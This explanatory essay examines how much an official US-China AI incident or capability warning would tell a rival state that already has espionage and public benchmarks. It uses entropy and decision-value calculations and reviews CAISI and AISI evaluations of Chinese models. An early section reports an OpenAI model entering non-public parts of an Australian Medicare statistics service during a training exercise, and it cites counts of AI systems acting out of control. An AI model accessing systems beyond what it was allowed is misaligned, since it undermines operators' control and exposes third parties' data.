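# How much an official AI warning tells a rival state that already has intelligence and public releases

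## What would one state's AI warning to another say, and why might it be old news?

An AI warning, or notification, is a message that one government sends another through an official channel to report an AI incident or a dangerous AI capability on the sender's side. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents, but their announcements did not mention capabilities.

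People disagree about how much an official AI warning would tell a rival state. Large states already spy on one another, test one another's public AI models, read one another's research and hire people who used to work for the other side. The redundancy claim holds that a warning would therefore mostly repeat what the recipient's analysts already know. If so, warning a rival reveals little, but it also does little to help the rival protect itself.

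### Frontier models, incidents and capability crossings

A frontier model is an AI model whose general ability is at or near the highest that any developer has reached at the time. The developer trains it on huge amounts of text, code and images, using many thousands of specialized chips, and then tests it. The company's staff often use the model for weeks or months before the public can, and some models are never released. During this internal deployment, only the developer's employees and any officials and outside testers it has given access know what the model can do.

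An incident is the malfunction, theft or misuse of a model. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

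A capability crossing occurs when a developer or tester finds that a model can do something defined in advance as dangerous, such as breaking into defended networks unaided. The finding usually comes from a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do specified harmful things. A crossing can occur without anyone being harmed, and there may be nothing for an outsider to notice. Two governments that set different thresholds could also disagree about whether the same test result gave them anything to report.

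Incidents and crossings can happen together, as in the Medicare case, which was also some evidence of what the model could do. But a serious incident can involve a model with no alarming abilities. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese blogger, retold one from a CNN report in 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) (roughly, "What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"). In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the US and Iran, American military analysts used an AI chatbot to process information on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is accurate, the danger came from people believing an ordinary error.

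An incident and a capability crossing call for different messages. After an incident, the rival state may already have seen the effects, perhaps on its own networks, and urgently wants to know the cause and whether anyone meant it. A capability crossing has had no effects yet, so a government that reports one is telling its rival about a possible future danger and about its own strength.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

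The United States and China held their first official talks on AI on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likened that session to "setting up the table" and found no concrete outcome in the public record. In September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that there had still been no second round. By then, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to resume talks. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on May 19, 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

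The idea of an alert system became public after Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Bessent then told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. In ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story, he said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

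Late on September 25, Washington time, the White House announced the result of Xi's state visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing published its own text on September 26. A ChinaTechNews.com article, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the AI passages of both. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version uses the term "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI incidents". The American version schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese version "in November 2026".

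*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence." Beijing kept the ordinary term. The difference may prove cosmetic, but if American officials ever read "SI" as covering only the most advanced systems, an error by a routine chatbot, like the one about the cargo ship, could fall outside their version of the deal and inside China's.

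The larger gaps concern how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what kind of notice each side would give. As of November 17, EconoTimes found nothing in the public materials on who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert. The announcements also contain no deadline, so a government could wait a day or several months before giving notice. Bessent has since spoken of "serious" incidents, which narrows the range of incidents but doesn't set a threshold.

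A hotline needs a threshold for alerts because incidents are common. Wang's essay on 虎嗅网 cites a count by the British organization CLTR of 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, with 306 in July alone. Officials would stop paying attention to a hotline that carried about ten alerts a day. For Wang, the main unresolved question is whether the sender alone judges that an incident seriously threatens national security or both sides must share a definition. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the New York-based Asia Society, places the difficulty inside the governments, arguing that an agreement between leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" if they lack agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds.

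In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said that the November summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Two governments can compare how they test for hacking ability without either disclosing how its best model scored.

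Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. A summary by the aggregator BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), mentions an agreement on guardrails but not what they are. Neither account makes clear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, scheduled a discussion for November 23 on how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026), so outside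 experts still regarded both as work in progress.

### How far the outside proposals go

The most detailed design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four functions:

1. develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. share information routinely on risks, incidents and each country's domestic rules;
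3. establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consult after an incident and review what happened.

They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks between the two countries survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, while existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

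This plan's notification procedures apply to incidents, so a message reporting that a model had crossed a capability threshold, when no incident had occurred, would go beyond them. None of the plan's four functions is an exchange of intelligence about what each side's models can do, although routine sharing on "AI risks" comes close.

Other proposals are similarly cautious. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes beginning with a short list of narrow model risks that both sides can treat as technical problems, and leaving red lines and limits on releases until they have rebuilt a minimum of trust. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends making regular talks a habit first. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details.

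### Six kinds of fact that a warning could carry

Suppose a government did send a capability warning. An invented example shows how many separate things it might disclose.

| Kind of fact | What the imaginary sender writes |
|---|---|
| That a model exists | A company here has a new model that it has not released. |
| What it can do | The model can break into a defended corporate network unaided. |
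| How it was built | The skill appeared after a new training method, run on a stated number of chips. |
| The evidence of hazard | The model succeeded in nine of ten test runs; logs and test conditions are attached. |
| The state of its safeguards | The company has secured the model against theft, but its filters against misuse are unreliable. |
| What the sender intends | The company will hold the model back for three months, and our military will not use it. |

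The sender can include some of these details and leave out others. A government could report the ability but not the training method, which would most directly help a rival build the same thing. It could also withhold the test logs, leaving the recipient to decide how much to trust a competitor's claim. Sharing the logs is risky because a skilled reader might work out from them something about how the model operates.

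In a warning about an incident, different facts matter most. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for notice and response, one government could misread a technical event as an attack. The facts that would prevent this are in the last two rows of the table, which cover which safeguard failed and that nobody gave the order. Explaining how the developer trained the model would hardly help.

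### The redundancy claim as an argument

The claim that a warning would be old news has three premises.

1. The rival has other channels, such as espionage, satellites, public releases, benchmark scores, papers and people who change jobs.
2. Those channels are accurate and timely enough for the rival's purposes.
3. The content of the warning lies within what those channels reveal.

If all three hold, the warning adds little to what the rival would have known at that moment without it. Probability theory offers ways to measure this marginal information by comparing how likely the rival thought the fact was before and after the warning.

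Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is harder to assess, because "enough" depends on what the rival wants to do. A ministry drafting a five-year research budget can work from a rough picture that is six months old. An agency trying to patch its networks before a new model reaches criminals needs details within days. Some strategic theories depend heavily on the second premise. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 theory in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, requires that states can observe such bids.

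The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Beijing can know a great deal about American AI, or Washington about Chinese AI, without knowing the particular thing in the message. An intelligence service might have a good estimate of a company's chips and staff but not know that a recent test went badly.

Some officials have talked as though the claim were false. Bessent called the current situation "opaque", though his government has large intelligence services. Former US officials similarly argued in July 2026 that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chan's advice to keep sensitive details out of early exchanges also makes sense only if the other side lacks some of them. This is weak evidence. Bessent and the former officials were arguing for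 talks and had reason to play up what they would yield, and none of them named a specific fact that intelligence had missed.

The second and third premises can also be true of one row in the table and false of another, so the claim may be only partly right. Suppose a developer put a model on sale a month ago, and foreign engineers have been using it ever since. A warning that the model exists and writes capable attack code would tell their government very little. But those engineers cannot see from outside whether thieves have copied the model from the company's servers, or whether the company plans to switch it off.

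## How can one measure what a warning adds?

An official who says that a rival "already knows" something may mean that the rival's analysts suspect it or that they have seen proof. Stating the rival's belief as a probability distinguishes these cases. A rival's prior is the probability it gives to a fact before a piece of evidence arrives, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. To isolate the effect of a warning, one uses as the prior the rival's belief after it has considered all its other sources.

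### Uncertainty in bits

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Its unit is the bit. Someone waiting for the toss of a fair coin faces one bit of uncertainty, and someone who is certain of the answer faces none. For a yes-or-no fact with probability p, the formula is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A probability of 0.3 gives 0.88 bits, nearly as much as the coin. A probability of 0.01 gives only 0.08.

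Now let X be the fact in question, such as whether a capability crossing has occurred. Let S be all the rival's other evidence, and let N be what comes through the official channel, which is either a warning or silence. H(X | S) stands for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the rival has studied S. The conditional mutual information is then:

I(X; N | S) = H(X | S) − H(X | S, N)

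The information the official channel (N) adds is the rival's uncertainty with its other evidence alone, minus its uncertainty when it also has the official channel. Strictly stated, the redundancy claim is that this difference is close to zero. N includes silence because a rival that expects to hear about every crossing learns something from each month without a message.

X must be one definite fact, so an analyst would have to repeat the calculation for each kind of fact in a warning.

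### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a company in the sender's country has built a model that can break into defended networks unaided. The rival's intelligence service raises an alarm in 70% of cases where a company has built such a model and in 10% of cases where none has.

In 1,000 such hypothetical situations, a crossing has occurred in 300. The service detects 210 of these and misses 90. In the other 700, it raises 70 false alarms and correctly raises no alarm 630 times. Of the 280 alarms, 210 are correct, so an alarm raises the rival's probability that a crossing has occurred from 0.3 to 0.75. Of the 720 cases with no alarm, 90 involve a crossing, so the absence of an alarm lowers that probability to 0.125.

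The rival started with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. It has 0.81 left after an alarm and 0.54 after none, a weighted average of 0.62, so its spies have removed about 0.26 bits. Although they catch most crossings, the rival is still far from certain after an alarm, because the probability of a crossing is then only 0.75.

A notification system in which the sender reports every crossing and never reports a false one would remove all the remaining uncertainty. It would add 0.62 bits on average, more than twice what the spies supplied. This is the most any system could add in this example, and a rival that doubted the sender's honesty would get less.

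The result depends heavily on how good the spies are. If they detect 95% of crossings and raise false alarms in only 2% of other cases, the rival's probability of a crossing is about 0.95 after an alarm and 0.02 without one. Intelligence has then already removed nearly four fifths of the original uncertainty, so a fully reliable notification system adds only 0.19 bits. The redundancy claim would be mostly right about that rival.

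A government deciding whether to send a warning cannot do this calculation with confidence, because it doesn't know how well the other side's spies are doing. If it thinks the two levels of intelligence are equally likely, it should expect its notification system to reveal about 0.4 bits.

### Most of the information comes from the misses

An average over many situations can hide how much a single message tells the rival. One message carries −log₂ q bits of information, where q is the probability the rival had assigned to what the message confirms. The table applies this formula to the weaker intelligence service.

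| Situation | Share of all cases | What comes through the channel | Bits in that message | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, and the spies raised an alarm | 21% | Warning | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Crossing, and the spies missed it | 9% | Warning | 3.00 | 0.27 |
| No crossing, but a false alarm | 7% | Silence | 2.00 | 0.14 |
| No crossing and no alarm | 63% | Silence | 0.19 | 0.12 |

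The last column adds up to the same 0.62 bits. A warning that confirms an alarm carries about 0.4 bits, and one that reveals a missed crossing carries 3. Missed crossings make up 9% of the cases but supply more than two fifths of the information. After several warnings that repeated what analysts knew, an official could therefore wrongly conclude that the channel was useless, even though the next warning might reveal a missed crossing.

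The gap between what the system adds on average and what a single warning can add is wider when crossings are rare. If the rival had the weaker spies and a prior of 5% instead of 30%, the notification system would add only about 0.22 bits on average, mostly because there would usually have been no crossing. But a warning about a crossing that the spies had missed would add nearly 6 bits.

Percentage points are simpler than logarithms, but they can give different totals for the same information depending on the order in which it arrives. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) requires, among other things, that the order in which someone reads the news make no difference, on average, to the total amount of information. Percentage points break this rule in the example above. If the rival hears from its spies first and the reliable channel second, its belief moves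 by an average of 51 points in total. If it hears from the channel first, its belief moves by 42 points, and the spies then add nothing. The rival ends up with the same truth in either order, and the total in bits is 0.88 both times.

### When does the information change a decision?

Bits don't measure what is at stake. A 3-bit surprise could concern a trivial change to a chatbot or a model that can shut down a power grid. Decision theorists therefore measure how much better someone can act with the information than without it.

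Frankel and Kamenica consider the simplest case, a choice between acting and not acting. The decision-maker acts if they believe the probability of some fact is above a cutoff, r. News has value only if it moves that belief across the cutoff, and its value is the distance between r and the new belief. With a cutoff of 0.5, moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, while moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, because the decision-maker would have acted anyway.

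Suppose the rival would put its network defenders on an emergency footing if it thought a crossing more than 60% likely. After an alarm from its spies, it puts the probability at 75% and has already acted, so a warning raises its confidence without changing what it does. After no alarm, it puts the probability at 12.5%, and a warning makes it act. A warning therefore changes its action only when the spies missed a crossing, which happens in 9% of all cases. If the absence of a warning reliably means there was no crossing, it also lets the rival call off the emergency in the 7% of cases where the spies raised a false alarm.

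A cutoff of 0.6 implies that a needless emergency harms the rival one and a half times as much as failing to respond to a real crossing. On Frankel and Kamenica's scale, where the two harms add up to 1, correcting a missed crossing is worth 0.4 and correcting a false alarm is worth 0.6. Multiplying each value by how often that correction occurs gives 0.036 for warnings and 0.042 for silences, so in this example the rival gets slightly more practical benefit from the sender's silence than from its warnings. The total of 0.078 drops to 0.014 with the better spies, a proportionally steeper fall than the one from 0.62 bits to 0.19.

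Different responses have different cutoffs, and the same channel can matter in opposite ways.

| What the rival is considering | It acts above | A warning changes its action in | Silence changes its action in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurrying up routine software patches | 0.1 | No cases | 70% of cases |
| Declaring an emergency | 0.6 | 9% | 7% |
| Sabotaging the other side's data centers | 0.9 | 30% | No cases |

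The rival would patch even at the lower probability of 0.125, so it is already patching when a warning arrives. An alarm alone would not lead it to sabotage, but every true warning would. The channel adds 0.62 bits in all three rows, but its practical effect depends on the decision, so a claim that warnings make no practical difference has to specify which decision it covers.

Information can also change beliefs and still have no value. In an exercise from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), two states of the world are equally likely and a source identifies the right one three times out of four. Someone who guesses the state from one report will be right 75% of the time. A second, independent report of the same quality raises their confidence to 90% if it agrees with the first and lowers it to 50% if it doesn't. But they will still guess right only 75% of the time,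 because the second report never gives them a reason to prefer the other answer.

### Which source is better for every purpose?

Even if the value of a source depends on the decision, one source can be at least as good as another for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell found the condition for this. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states his 1953 theorem in its modern form: every decision-maker does at least as well with source P as with source Q exactly when Q is a "garbling" of P, meaning that Q can be produced by scrambling P's reports at random, without looking at the truth again.

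The fully reliable notification system beats the intelligence service in this sense. Anyone who received its messages could imitate the spies by declaring an alarm after 70% of warnings and 10% of silences. The better intelligence service likewise beats the weaker one. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review of ways to divide information among sources, explains that someone who has only the better source can copy any strategy based on the poorer one by adding some randomness.

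Liang emphasizes that many pairs of sources cannot be ranked. Imagine a sender that reports only 60% of its crossings but never invents one. The rival's spies catch more crossings but also raise false alarms, and neither source is a garbling of the other. The rival's choice between them would depend on the action it was considering. For an emergency action with a cutoff of 0.6, the official reports would be worth 0.072 and the spies 0.042. For a milder precaution with a cutoff of 0.2, the reports would be worth 0.044 and the spies 0.054.

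Blackwell's ordering compares sources as alternatives, but a rival that receives a warning can still use its own intelligence. Liang shows that this difference matters. When two instruments measure the same quantity, adding the noisier one can still improve the estimate if its errors are independent of the other's.

Suppose the rival distrusts the sender so much that it expects a warning in 70% of real crossings and in 30% of other cases. Such warnings are a garbling of what the spies provide, so they are the poorer source for every decision. But if the two sources err independently, a warning that follows an alarm from the spies raises the rival's estimate of the probability of a crossing from 0.75 to 0.875. The warning would add nothing if the spies had already read the sender's draft. So showing that espionage is a better source than official warnings does not prove the redundancy claim.

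*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) summarizes a 2024 result by Brooks and colleagues that gives the stricter test. One source is worth at least as much as another, whatever else the recipient knows, only if every report from the first source either settles the fact in question or reveals what the second would have reported. Very few intelligence reports could do either.

### Substitutes and complements

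Two sources are substitutes when having one makes the other less valuable, and complements when it makes the other more valuable. Under the redundancy claim, espionage and warnings are substitutes. They are substitutes in the emergency example, where a rival with no spies would gain 0.12 from the fully reliable channel and a rival with the weaker spies gains 0.078.

But a warning can also show spies where to look. If an intelligence service can closely watch only one of ten companies, and a crossing is equally likely to have occurred at any of them, the service has a one in ten chance of watching the right one. A warning that names the company lets the service watch the right one, and it may then learn things the sender left out, such as how the company trained the model.

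Spies can confirm a warning too. Take the distrusted sender again, and suppose the rival will act only if its probability exceeds 0.8. From a prior of 0.3, a warning alone raises that probability to 0.5 and an alarm from its spies alone raises it to 0.75, so neither has any value on its own. Together they raise it to 0.875, which is enough for the rival to act.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) proposed a strict definition, under which two signals count as substitutes or complements only if they are so in every decision problem. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) objects that most pairs of signals fail this test, because they are substitutes for some decisions and complements for others. It also points out that signals often have several parts. One part may duplicate what the other source provides while another part completes it, so small changes in the decision can reverse the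 classification. In a warning, the statement that a model can break into networks may repeat what spies have reported, while a description of the kind of software flaw the model exploits becomes more useful to a government that knows where its own networks contain that flaw.

Shah and colleagues proved that, for a single decision, one source can reduce the value of another only if at least one of its possible reports would change what the recipient does. Otherwise the first source leaves the second's value unchanged or increases it. Intelligence that would never change what a government does therefore cannot make a warning less valuable to it, however much analysts have learned. The result holds even when the two sources' errors are related, and a computer has checked the proof.

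They illustrate it with three possible states of the world, three actions and the same two sources throughout, varying only what the decision-maker believes at the start:

- In one case, the first source cannot change the decision by itself. It still raises the value of the second from about 0.068 to 0.085, because it makes one of the three states less likely and leaves a question that the second source is good at answering.
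- In another, each source can change the decision, but they bear on different choices. Consulting the first makes the second 2.25 times as valuable.
- In the last, both bear on the same choice. The value of the second source collapses from 2.5 to about 0.09.

Spies and warnings are therefore most likely to substitute for each other when both answer the question that a government's next decision depends on. If spies have established that a dangerous model exists, but the government still has to decide whether the model's behavior was an accident or an attack, a warning about intent keeps most of its value.

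*Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) describes a way to express the same distinctions in bits. It separates information that sources share, information that only one source provides, and "synergy", which is available only by combining sources. For the fully reliable channel, 0.26 of the 0.88 bits available are shared with the weaker spies, 0.62 come only from the channel, and none are synergy. For the distrusted sender, a similar calculation gives about 0.06 bits added, all of it synergy. That sender's warning therefore adds little, and only for someone who also has the spies' information.

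### Measuring notice in time

These calculations all treat the rival's evidence, S, as fixed at one moment, but S grows as spies keep working and companies release models that anyone can test. Once a fact is public, the conditional mutual information is zero and a warning about it adds nothing. So it also makes sense to measure a warning by its lead time, the time between its arrival and the day the rival would have learned the fact anyway.

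If a model crosses a threshold four months before the company releases it and its abilities become obvious, a warning can give the rival at most four months of notice. Any delay in sending the warning reduces that notice, as does any discovery by spies before the release. The time between a model's completion and its release varies, but the same calculation applies.

Suppose a warning arrives two weeks after a crossing, and the rival's spies detect 70% of crossings, each after six weeks. If, for simplicity, we count the spies' alarm as knowledge, the warning gains the rival one month for those crossings. For the 30% that the spies miss, which the rival would otherwise learn of after four months, it gains three and a half months, so the average gain is 1.75 months. If the sender waits two months before reporting, the warning gains the rival nothing when the spies have caught the crossing and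 two months when they haven't, and the average falls to 0.6 months. Without a reporting deadline, a government could wait three months, and its warning would gain the rival only one month even for a crossing that every spy had missed.

The value of an extra month's notice depends on what the rival can do with it. If the rival needs ten weeks to repair its most exposed networks, three and a half months of notice lets it finish before the release, while one month leaves most of the work undone. A rival that can repair them in a week might do nearly as well with one month's notice. If the company never releases the model, there may be no public date to count back from. If the spies also miss that crossing, then without a warning the rival might learn of it only when someone uses the model against it.

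## What do rivals learn from releases, benchmarks and papers?

A rival can follow much of the other side's progress without spies, because companies sell their models, publish test scores and safety reports, and sometimes explain how they trained a system. The claim that an official warning would be redundant depends partly on how well outsiders can measure a model from such material. The best-documented attempts to do so are American tests of Chinese models.

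### How the US government tests a Chinese model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated up to then. On May 1, CAISI reported that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

1. **Get the model.** V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. CAISI ran it on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends.
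2. **Check the setup.** CAISI repeated a science test for which DeepSeek had published a score and got the same result, which made a configuration error unlikely.
3. **Run the benchmarks.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. CAISI used nine, covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and it committed itself to its set of benchmarks in advance.
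4. **Combine the scores.** A statistical model turned the results into one number for each AI model.
5. **Convert the number into time.** CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The statistical model comes from item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who sit exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

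p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using results from 35 models. It scales the scores so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

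The individual scores are much less uniform than a single number suggests.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
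| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

V4 Pro trails by more than 30 points on the two tests that developers cannot easily study in advance, but by 7 or less on six of the seven public ones. One likely reason is that public questions and answers circulate online and end up in training data, so a model can partly reproduce them. Developers can also train on similar tasks. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old.

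Z.ai, a Beijing company, made a similar claim for its model GLM-5.2, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Benchmark privacy can't fully explain these gaps, because the hacking puzzles are public and show the widest one. Those puzzles and PortBench both require a long series of actions, and V4 Pro may be weaker at that.

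### CAISI's other evaluations

CAISI's method has changed quickly. When it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it used eight benchmarks in four domains, but did not publish a combined score or an estimate of the model's lag in months. Kimi scored 40% on a set of hacking tasks where GPT-5 scored 73.5%, and it beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. CAISI concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

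By July 2026 CAISI was estimating a separate trend for hacking. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Part of the apparent narrowing of China's overall lag, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, may come from a change of tests. V4 Pro had done badly on an abstract reasoning test, and the scores CAISI published for GLM-5.2 don't include one.

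Later that month, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot released the model and before its weights were due. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a few tests, and the margin of error was wider than for other models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. NIST also lists an update from CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, on GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model from August 2026.

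These evaluations appeared between one and five weeks after each model's release. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. Policy papers are also an open source for rivals. Huxiu's Chinese translation of the think tank's report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026; roughly, "Hawkish US report makes a rare admission of losing ground on two fronts"), carried an editor's note advising readers to use it to understand how Americans think about Chinese AI.

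### How many months behind?

The research group Epoch AI regularly estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose parameters companies keep private. Its estimates, collected in *Open-weight models*, were about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026 it estimated that the lag in hacking was six to seven months. The British institute AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the hacking lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

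| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Its own V4 | 3–6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
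| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |
| Center for a New American Security, 2026 | Chinese AI in general | 3–12 |

Part of the disagreement between CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of the lag comes from comparing different models. Epoch scores V4 Pro at 149.2 on its general index. GPT-5 was the first model to reach that level, scoring 150 in August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro's release. That lag matches CAISI's figure. Epoch's four months is an average for the strongest open-weight models, and V4 Pro wasn't the strongest. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days earlier, scored 151.0. Closed models first passed that score in November 2025, so by the same method its lag was five months.

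A difference of 1.8 points changed the lag by three and a half months, although the two models' margins of error overlap. Epoch's 90% range for V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2. The low end gives a lag of about ten and a half months, and the high end about five months. The scores are fairly precise, but closed models' scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so a small error in a score can move the matching date by a whole product generation.

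A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI found that the average four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. But they gained almost 9 points in the five months to April 2026. When the leaders speed up, the same gap in ability equals fewer months, so a shorter lag doesn't always mean the follower has come closer.

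The lag also varies by skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on short hacking tasks, but only a model almost seven months old on simulated multi-step attacks. It warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would soon match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If Epoch measured the lag from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model matched closed models from January or February, before the jump.

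Another measure of the lag is when a model first completes a task. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts in July, a lag of three months. But Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, so it was much further behind in reliability.

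*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap was around 3 percent. That figure could be consistent with a lag of several months. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's table, V4 Pro is within 3 points of GPT-5.5.

An estimate of "five to ten months behind" may be good enough for setting a research budget, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has crossed a given threshold. Two models with the same overall score can differ widely in hacking ability, so analysts have to test for that directly.

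### The case against CAISI's figure

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, its private test. The test stays useful only while developers haven't seen it, but without seeing it, DeepSeek can't examine the tasks for mistakes or show that CAISI ran DeepSeek's model badly.

The weighting is open to dispute too. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight. In the V4 Pro results, hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, both with gaps above 30 points, while mathematics has three tests on which the models are nearly level. The nine gaps average 14 points, but averaging within each domain first raises the figure to 20. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test.

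Small choices in test setup can affect benchmark scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and the comparison models scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

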